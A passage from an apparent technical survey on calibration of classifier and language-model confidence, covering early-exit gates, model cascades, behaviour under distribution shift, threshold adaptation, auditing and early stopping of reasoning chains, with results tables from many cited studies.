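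Calibration can also be measured without bins. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses a method by Błasiok and Nakkiran, whose summary figure is called smooth ECE. To estimate the accuracy at a confidence of 0.80, the method averages the results of all predictions, giving the most weight to those with confidence near 0.80. This avoids arbitrary bin edges, but predictions with similar confidence can still cancel each other out. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that the resulting plots also leave out sharpness, which is how well confidence distinguishes easy inputs from hard ones. The constant classifier would look perfect in such a plot.

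These biases can change which calibration method looks best. For ten image networks, Roelofs and colleagues asked which of three methods was best according to a detailed statistical model of each network. Using the standard ECE led to the same choice for three of the networks, and using the sweep did for seven. Even the better estimators needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a true calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could detect only errors above 10%. If only a tenth of 10,000 validation images reach an exit, the resulting 1,000 examples are too few to tell a calibration error of 2% from none.

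### Opposite errors that cancel

ECE can be zero even when confidence is too low for some inputs and too high for others, and more data would not solve this problem. Suppose a classifier gives 500 daytime and 500 night photographs a confidence of 0.80, and is right on 90% of the daytime ones and 70% of the night ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero with any number of bins. A gate that accepts these answers has an error rate of 10% by day and 30% by night.

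An operator who suspects a difference between day and night can measure the two separately. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such groups without knowing in advance what they are. If $f(X)$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they want to estimate

$$\delta(x) = E\,[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,] ,$$

which is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. A single answer reveals almost nothing about $\delta(x)$, so they average $Y - f(X)$ over similar inputs. They train a small network to decide what counts as similar. It arranges the inputs so that these local averages are as far from zero as possible, and a penalty keeps it from isolating single inputs, whose averages would be pure noise. In an artificial dataset with three groups whose errors cancelled overall,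 the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

They then applied the method to twelve language models on four datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions, and in the fourth the model predicts which of two responses a person preferred. For each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, they measured the smooth ECE on all test examples, on those where the model appeared overconfident, and on those where it appeared underconfident. In 18 combinations, the error in the worse of these two groups was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and the worse group contained 41% of the examples on average. The difference was 0.124 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on MMLU. It was close to zero in many other combinations, so a low overall error sometimes accurately describes the whole dataset.

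A search for bad groups will find some by chance. To check this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training labels and repeated the whole search 20 times for six combinations. The differences were larger with the real labels in all six, but not always by much. For Qwen3-8B on the preference data, the difference was 0.135 with the real labels and 0.063 with shuffled ones. For the Llama model on MMLU, it was 0.124 with the real labels and 0.025 with shuffled ones. Since shuffled labels can produce a difference of 0.06, some of the 18 cases may be weaker than they appear.

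Temperature scaling and similar methods lowered the overall calibration error, but often made calibration worse on examples where it had been good. This is expected because a correction that depends only on confidence must make the same adjustment to the day and night photographs when their confidence is the same. A correction based on the estimated $\delta(x)$ reduced the error in both the overconfident and underconfident groups. In several model families, the variation between groups increased with model size.

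The study covers final outputs of models without post-training and does not test gates. But the inputs that reach a later exit also form a group with its own calibration error, and this group is easy to identify because the earlier exits have already separated it from the rest.

### Calibration methods that blur the difference between right and wrong

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether methods that lower the ECE also help to tell right answers from wrong ones. They found that most do not, and that several do harm. Five of the methods change how the network is trained:

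- Mixup trains on blends of two images, with correspondingly blended labels.
- Label smoothing sets the target for the true class slightly below 1.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with confidence.
- CS-KD penalises differences between the predictions for images of the same class.
- The L1 penalty discourages large raw scores.

The table gives their results for a 110-layer ResNet. The last column is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible shares of accepted inputs. The final row gives results for a remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose.

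| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Average error among accepted answers, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.850 | 0.99% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.840 | 1.51% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.829 | 2.45% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.842 | 1.07% |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 0.840 | 1.80% |
| L1 penalty | 0.872 | 0.827 | 1.42% |
| Flat minima | 0.938 | 0.872 | 0.56% |

Mixup lowered the network's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%, but neither improved the AUROC. The AUROC fell less on ImageNet, from 0.859 with ordinary training to between 0.848 and 0.857 with mixup, label smoothing and focal loss.

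Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the methods' effect on right answers. An overconfident network needs lower confidence on its wrong answers, but these methods lower confidence on all answers. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but the right answers become underconfident and their confidence overlaps more with that of the wrong ones. ECE does not penalise this overlap. In fact, a group of answers with confidence 0.80 is calibrated only if one in five is wrong.

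Their data also show that the harm depends on the threshold. At a threshold lenient enough to accept 95% of the right answers, the ResNet's gate on CIFAR-10 would also accept 45% of the wrong answers with ordinary training and 41% with mixup. Mixup was slightly better by this measure on all four networks they trained on CIFAR-10, though its AUROC was lower on all four. On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered the average error among accepted answers for three of the four networks, because it made the networks more accurate. For one of them, a ConvMixer, the average fell from 7.7% to 7.1% while the AUROC hardly changed.

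Temperature scaling is different because it leaves the network unchanged. A temperature fitted on validation images slightly lowered the AUROC, and even the temperature that worked best on the test images barely improved it. Kubaty and colleagues later found small gains in their early-exit failure prediction score, a slightly different measure. Both studies suggest that temperature scaling changes the order of the inputs only slightly.

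A classifier can have both low calibration error and good separation. Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to seek flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. It trains the network against small disturbances of the weights and averages the weights from different stages of training. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ResNet's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938 and lowered its ECE from 4.14% to 0.50%. Choosing intermediate layers for each language also improved both measures for Llama 3 (see the previous section).

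### What the alternatives measure

The two invented classifiers show how the common measures differ. The last column shows the two-level classifier after a correction that lowers its 0.98 confidence to 0.93, the actual accuracy at that level.

| Measure | Constant confidence | Two levels | Two levels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.188 | 0.137 | 0.135 |
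| Error when answering 60% of inputs | 25% | 7% | 7% |
| Error when answering all inputs | 25% | 20% | 20% |

AUROC shows that the constant classifier is useless, but the correction does not change it, so it cannot show that a threshold of 0.9 lets through more errors than the confidence implies. It also does not measure accuracy, so a classifier that makes many errors can have the same AUROC as one that makes few.

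The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Kumar and colleagues note that it is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term for sharpness. For the two-level classifier, the calibration part is $0.6 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0015$, about 1% of the score. The score ranks the classifiers sensibly, but an operator relying on it would hardly notice the overconfidence that more than triples the expected errors at a threshold of 0.9.

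A plot of the error rate against the share of inputs answered comes closest to what an operator needs for deferral. It shows that this classifier can answer 60% of inputs with a 7% error rate. Correcting the confidence does not change the curve, because the answers stay ranked in the same order. The correction only makes the confidence reflect the 7% error rate, so an operator who wants at most 5% errors can see that no threshold will achieve it.

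For stopping early, the corresponding curve plots accuracy against computation. Unlike the other measures, it includes the effect of later exits. Comparing methods at a single point can mislead, since one method may be better with little computation and another with a lot. Aperstein and Apartsin therefore compare methods over eight settings, from cautious to aggressive. The curve does not show whether a threshold chosen on one set of inputs will give the same accuracy on another.

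### What an operator should measure

An operator who has chosen the thresholds should run the complete system, gate included, on labelled inputs that played no part in the choice. At each exit, the operator counts the inputs that arrive, the answers that the gate accepts and the errors among them. Running the full network on the same inputs shows which errors come from stopping early. An invented test with 2,000 inputs might give this result:

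| Exit | Inputs that arrive | Answers accepted | Errors | Error rate | Errors of the full network on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 15 |
| Second | 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 8% | 25 |
| Last | 500 | 500 | 150 | 30% | 150 |

Stopping early adds 20 errors, or one percentage point, which may be acceptable given the computation saved. The same gate looks worse as a way to decide which answers to trust. The two early exits have a combined error rate of 4%, but answers from the second exit are wrong twice as often. If the system can defer, the last exit needs a threshold too.

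Testing one gate takes less data than testing calibration at every level of confidence. With the two-level classifier, 1,000 inputs produce 600 accepted answers, 42 of them wrong, which puts the true error rate between roughly 5% and 9% and rules out the promised 2%. A small sample can still mislead, since 100 right answers out of 100 are compatible with an error rate of 3%. The operator should also repeat the count for any groups that matter, such as night photographs or questions in a particular language, and account for the downsides of each deferral, including errors by the person or model that receives the input.

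## Whether the confidence survives a change of inputs

A gate that passes a test on labelled inputs may still fail on inputs of another kind. After deployment, a camera lens may get dirty, a network trained on photographs may receive drawings, or the tone of news articles may change. Such distribution shifts usually lower accuracy. If confidence fell just as much, the gate would send more inputs onward and prevent many of the new errors. Experiments since 2019 show that confidence usually falls less than accuracy does.

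### Calibration fitted on clean images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, 2019) trained their networks and fitted the temperatures on clean images, then compared calibration methods on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and fog, each at five strengths. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over the 80 distorted versions of each collection.

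| Data | Method | ECE, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| | Average of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| | Average of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

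Temperature scaling still helped, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.18 or more on a quarter of the distorted versions of CIFAR-10. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks worked best under strong distortion. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but they need five times the computation of one, which defeats the purpose of early exits.

Confidence is even less reliable when inputs come from classes that were absent from training. In one test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria also received DNA from 60 other classes. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

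The robustness test of Kubaty and colleagues provides similar figures for an early-exit network, a ResNet trained and calibrated on photographs.

| Test pictures | Accuracy at 50% of full cost, plain | Accuracy, calibrated | ECE, plain | ECE, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.3% | 76.9% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Clip art | 28.9% | 29.4% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Paintings | 26.8% | 26.7% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
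| Sketches | 17.3% | 17.5% | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Infographics | 10.7% | 11.0% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Rough drawings | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.16 | 0.34 |

According to the paper's text, temperature scaling lowers the ECE on unseen kinds of pictures, but its figures show an increase on all five. This is probably because the plain network was trained with Mixup, which tends to lower confidence, and so was underconfident on photographs. Temperature scaling then raised its confidence to match its accuracy on photographs. On the other pictures accuracy fell sharply, so the original, lower confidence fit better. Temperature scaling will therefore probably improve calibration under a shift if it lowers confidence on clean data, and worsen it if it raises confidence.

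Calibration hardly changed the accuracy at a given amount of computation. Switching from photographs to other pictures also damaged the order of the confidence scores. The calibrated network's early-exit failure prediction score, for which 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, fell from 0.84 on photographs to between 0.55 and 0.64 on the other pictures.

### Harder inputs that stop earlier

Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, tested networks with six intermediate exits on distorted CIFAR images. Calibration error rose at every exit. More images left before the first exit that would have classified them correctly, and more images went past a correct exit and left later with a wrong answer. For a 56-layer ResNet, an ideal gate that always stops at the first correct exit would have achieved the following:

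| Images | Accuracy of last layer | Accuracy of ideal gate | Computation used by ideal gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.2% | 96.3% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 66.7% | 80.1% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 68.9% | 83.6% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100, distorted | 42.2% | 60.3% | 62% |

On distorted images, real gates gained only about one point over the last layer, and the gap between them and the ideal gate grew by about five points on average. Part of this growth is unavoidable, because the ideal gate also gets credit for lucky guesses and has more errors to correct when the last layer does badly.

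Mehra and colleagues attribute most of the premature exits to poor calibration. However, if the confidence were merely too high, a higher threshold would compensate for it, and in their experiments it did not close the gap. With a higher threshold, fewer images exited too early, but more went from a correct prediction at one exit to a wrong one at a later exit.

In a cascade, a shift in inputs can even reduce the number of deferrals. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* pairs a small image network with an 18-layer ResNet and keeps the confidence threshold at 0.7. The distorted images are in sequences of 30 frames, with the distortion gradually worsening.

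| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, distorted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the cascade | 92.2% | 80–85% | 74.4% | 51–59% |
| Share of images deferred | 50.5% | 34–39% | 78.7% | 59–62% |

The small model kept more images when it should have deferred more. Its answers also changed less from frame to frame, so an operator tracking only speed and stability would have thought the system had improved.

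Sudden noise caused two other kinds of failure. On CIFAR-10 with mild noise, the large model was still right on 84% of images, but the small model's confidence poorly predicted which images to defer. The noise lowered deferral quality from 0.69 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. On CIFAR-100 with severe noise, both models were right less than 10% of the time, so no gate could have made the cascade accurate.

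Statistical guarantees on the threshold do not prevent this, because they assume that new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, as Wynn and colleagues state. In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) added noise to photographs that a model had to caption. The table shows each early-exit method's speed relative to the full model and how far it fell below the full model on a score of agreement with human captions. Bajpai and Hanawal's own method adapts the threshold during use.

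| | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the full model | 145.8 | 142.5 | 133.2 | 128.6 |
| Loss, method of Schuster and colleagues | 6.5 (1.46×) | 11.0 (1.55×) | 10.5 (1.63×) | 18.3 (1.72×) |
| Loss, method of Jazbec and colleagues | 5.5 (1.38×) | 8.2 (1.47×) | 6.8 (1.54×) | 11.7 (1.68×) |
| Loss, adaptive threshold | 2.9 (1.72×) | 2.8 (1.70×) | 2.7 (1.77×) | 3.1 (1.81×) |

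With either risk-control method, the captioning model exited earlier as the images got noisier. The loss from early exits, which risk control is supposed to limit, more than doubled between clean images and the noisiest ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 15 satellite-image models under distortions such as cloud and motion blur and found a related problem. On average, for 9.9% of test images, the distortion substantially changed the model's internal representation and the model gave a confident wrong answer. A gate that defers uncertain images would not defer any of these. The paper also found that the models' confidence could not be used to detect the shift. In the CIFAR cascade, an operator could have detected a shift by logging deferral rates. But an operator with no reason to suspect a shift could easily take the drop in deferrals as a sign of easier inputs.

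### The same news in another style

Language models can fail in the same way when only the style of a text changes. Singh and colleagues asked three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake, without training them for the task. The articles came from PolitiFact (90 test articles), LUN (1,500) and GossipCop (1,584). The models chose between A and B, and the researchers varied which letter meant "real" so that a preference for one letter would not distort the results. They used the logit lens to read the answer and its confidence at every layer.

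Singh and colleagues then tested the models on four restyled versions of each collection, with the facts unchanged. The accuracy and ECE figures for the restyled versions are averages over all four, calculated from the changes the researchers report.

| Model | Collection | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, restyled | Accuracy, worst version | ECE, original | ECE, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
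| Llama 3 | PolitiFact | 74% | 45% | 33% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| | LUN | 87% | 49% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| | GossipCop | 60% | 37% | 33% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 | PolitiFact | 77% | 43% | 32% | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| | LUN | 89% | 53% | 41% | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| | GossipCop | 62% | 36% | 31% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Mistral | PolitiFact | 74% | 52% | 37% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| | LUN | 77% | 51% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| | GossipCop | 59% | 40% | 36% | 0.18 | 0.40 |

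Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by between 0.23 and 0.35. On the most damaging version, all nine combinations of model and collection did significantly worse than a coin toss.

Singh and colleagues describe confidence under restyling as staying near 0.95, but their ECE figures imply a somewhat lower average for two of the models. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Llama 3's average confidence on restyled LUN articles was at most 0.82, down from at least 0.85 on the originals. Its confidence therefore fell a little, while its accuracy fell by 38 points.

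On the original articles, the last layers reduced temporary overconfidence, as they do in Phi-2. On the restyled articles, accuracy stayed near or below 50% through the upper layers, and ECE stayed high all the way to the output. So running more layers would not have exposed the errors.

Temperature scaling could not fully fix this either. If the probabilities are computed over only the two options, the chosen one always has a probability of at least 0.5, however high the temperature, so a model that is right 33% of the time remains overconfident by at least 17 percentage points.

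Singh and colleagues compared articles with rewrites of them in four tones. Across all models and collections, objective and neutral rewrites changed the ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10, while sensational and emotional ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. This may be because an alarmist tone makes every article sound fake, which removes a cue that the models rely on.

The problem may not be specific to judging truth. Singh and colleagues caution that the sensational and emotional rewrites may be less familiar to the models, which could affect any task. To test this, they propose having the models identify the topic of the same rewritten articles, and they call this the most important experiment still to do. GPT-3.5 produced all the rewrites in the comparison of tones, so its writing style may also contribute. The PolitiFact results rest on only 90 articles, and the three models are small by current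 standards.

People can also deliberately craft inputs that mislead a gate, as *Forced Deferral* (2026) shows for cascades.

### Resetting the threshold on recent inputs

Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that their lookup tables do badly when the inputs shift, and suggest updating them continuously with fresh data, which requires correct answers for recent inputs. According to *Conformal Cascade* (2026), operators of ordinary confidence gates have to search for a new threshold on labelled data whenever the pair of models, the benchmark or the mix of difficulty changes. New labels also cannot help much if confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

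An operator without labels can still restore the old exit rates. In the CIFAR-10 cascade, this would mean raising the threshold until half of the images are deferred again. But half may no longer be the right share, since harder images probably need to be deferred more often.

*A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) divides methods for new kinds of text into those that adapt the threshold and those that adapt the hidden states. Bajpai and Hanawal's method for noisy photographs adapts the threshold. They train a small additional network to give each prediction a reliability score $g$ between 0 and 1, and multiply it by the confidence $c$. Using a threshold that makes an input leave at layer $i$ earns a reward of

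$$r = c_i\, g_i - \mu\, i ,$$

where $\mu$ is a small penalty per layer. The system tries ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1 and increasingly uses those with the highest average reward, while occasionally trying the others again. It never needs a label.

The reward is only as good as $g$, which comes from the original training data. If a shift produces wrong answers with high confidence and high reliability scores, the system will learn to accept them sooner. $g$ evidently remained useful in the noise experiment, but the results do not show how much of the benefit came from changing the threshold and how much from the score itself.

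*DAdEE* (2024) keeps the old threshold and trains the network so that texts from the new domain produce hidden states like those from the old one. This requires many unlabelled texts from the new domain before the network is used there. It can also fail if texts from the two domains end up with similar hidden states but have different correct answers.

Other methods keep updating an image network's weights during use. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that such a network can collapse without warning, becoming less accurate than before and confident in wrong answers. Resetting the weights at fixed intervals discards useful changes and may come too late. The paper instead runs a large and a small model together and relies more on whichever stays more stable. Adapting a network can also improve its accuracy without improving the gate. When Mehra and colleagues updated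 the averages that their networks use to rescale values between layers, accuracy on distorted images rose by about ten points, but calibration improved only slightly. Training on mixtures of distorted images improved both, but it has to be done before deployment.

### Guarantees that allow for change

Risk control can allow for a shift if the operator knows how the mix of inputs has changed. Aldirawi and colleagues analyse a version that weights each held-out example by how much more or less common such inputs have become. Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out photographs show daytime scenes and 100 show night scenes, but the two are equally common in use. Each daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night photograph gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If early exits lose 1% of answers by day and 12% at night, the unweighted loss is 2.1%, while the weighted loss is 6.5%, which matches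 the true loss in use.

The correction makes the estimate less certain, because 100 photographs now determine half of it. The estimate is about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted examples. Capping large weights makes it less variable but biases it. The method also fails if the new inputs have no counterpart among the held-out ones, or if the right answers to the same inputs have changed.

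If the operator learns after each decision whether the answer was right, the threshold can follow the errors. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the gate accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, $\epsilon$ the allowed share of such errors among all inputs, and $\gamma$ a step size. After each input the threshold becomes

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \epsilon) .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, an error raises the threshold by 0.0095 and any other result lowers it by 0.0005. Adding up the steps over $T$ inputs gives

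$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \epsilon + \frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\gamma T} .$$

The threshold cannot rise much above 1, because above 1 the gate accepts nothing and so makes no errors. If the threshold starts at 0.9, the share of errors after 1,000 inputs is therefore at most about 6.1%, whatever the inputs are. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) proves a long-run guarantee of this type for risk control, and shows that it depends only on the update rule, not on how past examples are weighted.

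But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. After many easy inputs, the threshold may have drifted down to 0.5. If the inputs then change suddenly and the gate starts to accept confident wrong answers, it may take more than 50 errors to bring the threshold back to 1.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Both methods rely on the model's confidence to pick out the errors. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can override that confidence. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) compares an input's features $\phi$ with their average $m$ in the training data, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

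$$d(x) = (\phi - m)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi - m) ,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training data vary little. If the distance exceeds that of 95% of training examples, the system treats the answer as having at least a 50% chance of being wrong, whatever the model's confidence. With an expert who is always right, it then defers whenever consulting the expert costs less than half as much as an error.

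The exits can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. *MOOD* (2021) gives each exit its own threshold, set so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) tries to detect each unfamiliar input at the layer where it is easiest to distinguish from familiar ones, because some differences are in simple features that the last layers discard.

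A detector needs no labels from the new inputs, but many of its alarms are false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the detector flags 80% of them along with 5% of the familiar ones, only about one flagged input in seven is unfamiliar. The detector also misses shifts that leave the features within their usual range, and cases where the inputs look the same but the correct answers have changed. Deferring a flagged input to a larger model helps little if the shift has made that model less accurate too.

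### Auditing early answers

An operator can audit early exits by letting a small random share of the exiting inputs continue and comparing their early answers with the full network's. In the four-exit network from the tiger example, auditing 2% of the images that leave at the first exit would add an average of about 0.6 million operations per image to the 6.9 million each already needs. The audit needs no labels, but it measures only the loss from stopping early. It would not show that strong noise also lowered the full model's score by 17 points in the captioning experiment, or that the full model's answers on restyled news were mostly wrong.

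Auditing for correctness therefore needs a person or another reliable source of answers. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) reduces the work by checking every answer below a confidence threshold and only a random share of the others. An error found in an answer that had a 10% chance of being audited counts ten times, to account for errors in unaudited answers. The threshold then moves up or down much as in the update rule above. Auditing less often saves labour but makes the error estimates vary more, because each error found counts for more.

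The number of audits needed depends on the error rate the operator wants to rule out. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no error in 300 audits would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) gives the same figure for models that stand in for laboratory experiments. It also shows that audits must sample the cases the system selects. For a gate, these are the accepted answers at each exit. Audits from before a shift provide little evidence about the error rate after it.

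Checking for trouble after every audit creates a statistical problem, because someone who looks often enough will eventually see a bad run by chance. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, solve it with an imaginary bet that the loss exceeds the limit. If $z_i$ is the loss on input $i$ and $b_i$ the size of the bet, a starting stake of 1 grows or shrinks to

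$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + b_i\,(z_i - \epsilon)\bigr) .$$

As long as the expected loss stays within the limit, the stake does not grow on average, so an alarm that goes off when the stake reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period of use. With a limit of 5% and a constant bet of 2, each error multiplies the stake by 2.9 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.9. The alarm then goes off after roughly 23 inputs if the error rate jumps to 20% at the start, and after about 260 if it jumps to 10%. At 7%, the stake tends to shrink with this bet, so detecting such a small excess requires a smaller bet.

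The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs the true label after every decision. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model, and still limit false alarms. In an early-exit system, the full network could perhaps supply the synthetic labels.

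The gate still needs repair after an alarm. Timans and colleagues monitor many thresholds at once and discard each one whose stake reaches the limit. If none remains, the model itself needs an update. Their guarantee does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

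## Stopping and deferring in language models

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* saves computation by running fewer layers for some tokens. Reasoning models can instead save computation by writing fewer tokens, each of which still passes through all the layers. These models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often thousands of words, and many continue after they have reached the right answer. A gate can end the reasoning and make the model answer at once.

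### How stopping a chain of reasoning differs

An exit in an image network has its own classifier, which produces an answer with almost no extra computation. A language model halfway through its reasoning may not have stated an answer, so the gate often has to prompt the model for one, which takes extra tokens. Unlike in an image network, later exits use the same network as earlier ones and differ only in the text written so far, which may contain new mistakes as well as new insights.

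The number of exits also varies and can be large. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, treat each "Wait" in the reasoning as a possible exit. In a 14-billion-parameter model, this divided the reasoning into about 15 pieces on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and about 56 on AIME 2024, a harder contest for school students. As in early-exit networks, each exit is another chance to stop on a confident mistake. If a wrong answer independently had a 2% chance of passing the confidence threshold at each of 50 exits, it would pass at least once 64% of the time. Real exits are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a threshold that rarely lets a wrong answer through at a single exit can still do so often over a whole chain of reasoning.

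To see how much reasoning was unnecessary, Yang and colleagues stopped the model at various points in its reasoning on the 30 AIME problems and made it answer. For about 75% of the problems, at least one stopping point gave the right answer, and for 37%, one in the first half of the reasoning did. The model solved some problems only when its reasoning was cut short. As with the seven classifiers of Kaya and colleagues, counting a problem as solved if any exit gets it right overstates what a gate could achieve. Lucky guesses are less likely here, though, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

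### Confidence in a trial answer

The gate of Yang and colleagues needs no training. When the model writes "Wait", the system replaces that word with a request for the final answer. The model then writes a trial answer of $n$ tokens, and the gate averages the highest token probability at each position:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, p_i(v) .$$

If $C$ is above a threshold, typically 0.95, the model stops reasoning. Otherwise, the system discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning from "Wait". The table shows averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, another mathematics contest and a set of graduate-level science questions.

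| Parameters | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, early exit | Words, full reasoning | Words, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 70.5% | 74.6% | 3,785 | 2,398 |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.3% | 3,850 | 2,180 |
| 7 billion | 51.9% | 57.6% | 2,871 | 2,024 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.1% | 36.9% | 3,457 | 2,389 |

The savings are large and consistent. The accuracy gains are less certain, because the averages give the same weight to small and large test sets. The 14-billion-parameter model gained ten points on AIME (three problems) and lost five on the other contest (two problems). Some of the gain may also come from stopping early enough to give an answer at all. In one of the paper's examples, the model with full reasoning kept checking two conflicting results and never answered. The 2026 version of the paper by Yang and colleagues covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks, and reports average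 reductions in length of 19% to 80% and accuracy gains of 0.3% to 5.0%.

On MATH-500, confidence thresholds between 0.94 and 0.97 gave similar results, while a threshold of 0.90 shortened the text only slightly more and reduced accuracy a lot. The useful range is therefore narrow and close to 1. These results do not show that a confidence of 0.95 means 95% accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* found that individual token probabilities can be poorly calibrated and bunched near the extreme in mathematical reasoning, and that patterns over the whole reasoning chain gave more reliable signals.

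Averaging over tokens makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose the token that decides whether an answer is right has a probability of 0.5 and every other token has 0.99. The average is 0.75 in a two-token answer, so the gate continues, but 0.98 in a 40-token piece of code, so the gate stops. Yang and colleagues observed this dilution in programming tasks, where a higher threshold improved accuracy but lengthened the output.

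They also tried "Alternatively" instead of "Wait" as the exit signal. With the 14-billion model, this cut the average number of pieces from 34 to 10. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, while the saving in length fell from 43% to 31%. They attribute the higher accuracy to longer pieces, which let each trial answer be based on more complete reasoning. Having fewer chances to stop on a confident mistake would also raise accuracy.

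A model can also keep reasoning after a gate triggers a stop. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, sometimes continued past the marker that should end its reasoning. Its output was 24% shorter with the gate, but it made three more errors.

Measured savings also depend on which tokens are counted. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) includes the tokens of every trial answer when it measures this method, which matters for code because each trial answer is long. The paper's own approach trains the model on its own confidence so that it reasons more briefly without a gate. Of four training signals, only confidence produced savings that grew steadily while accuracy stayed near the original level.

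The results of Yang and colleagues best fit the second of the three views. Their gate works with an uncalibrated score, provided someone tunes the threshold. It has no guarantee, and nothing in the experiments suggests that a threshold of 0.95 would suit another score.

### How post-training and reasoning affect calibration

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why a reasoning model's confidence may not match its accuracy. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size.

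Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would lower the loss, and pretraining should produce such an easy improvement. But the model can make this shift only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

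Post-training can break this calibration because it often optimizes for something other than accurate text prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the pretrained version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than one also trained on people's preferences. Across the study, post-trained models were usually overconfident.

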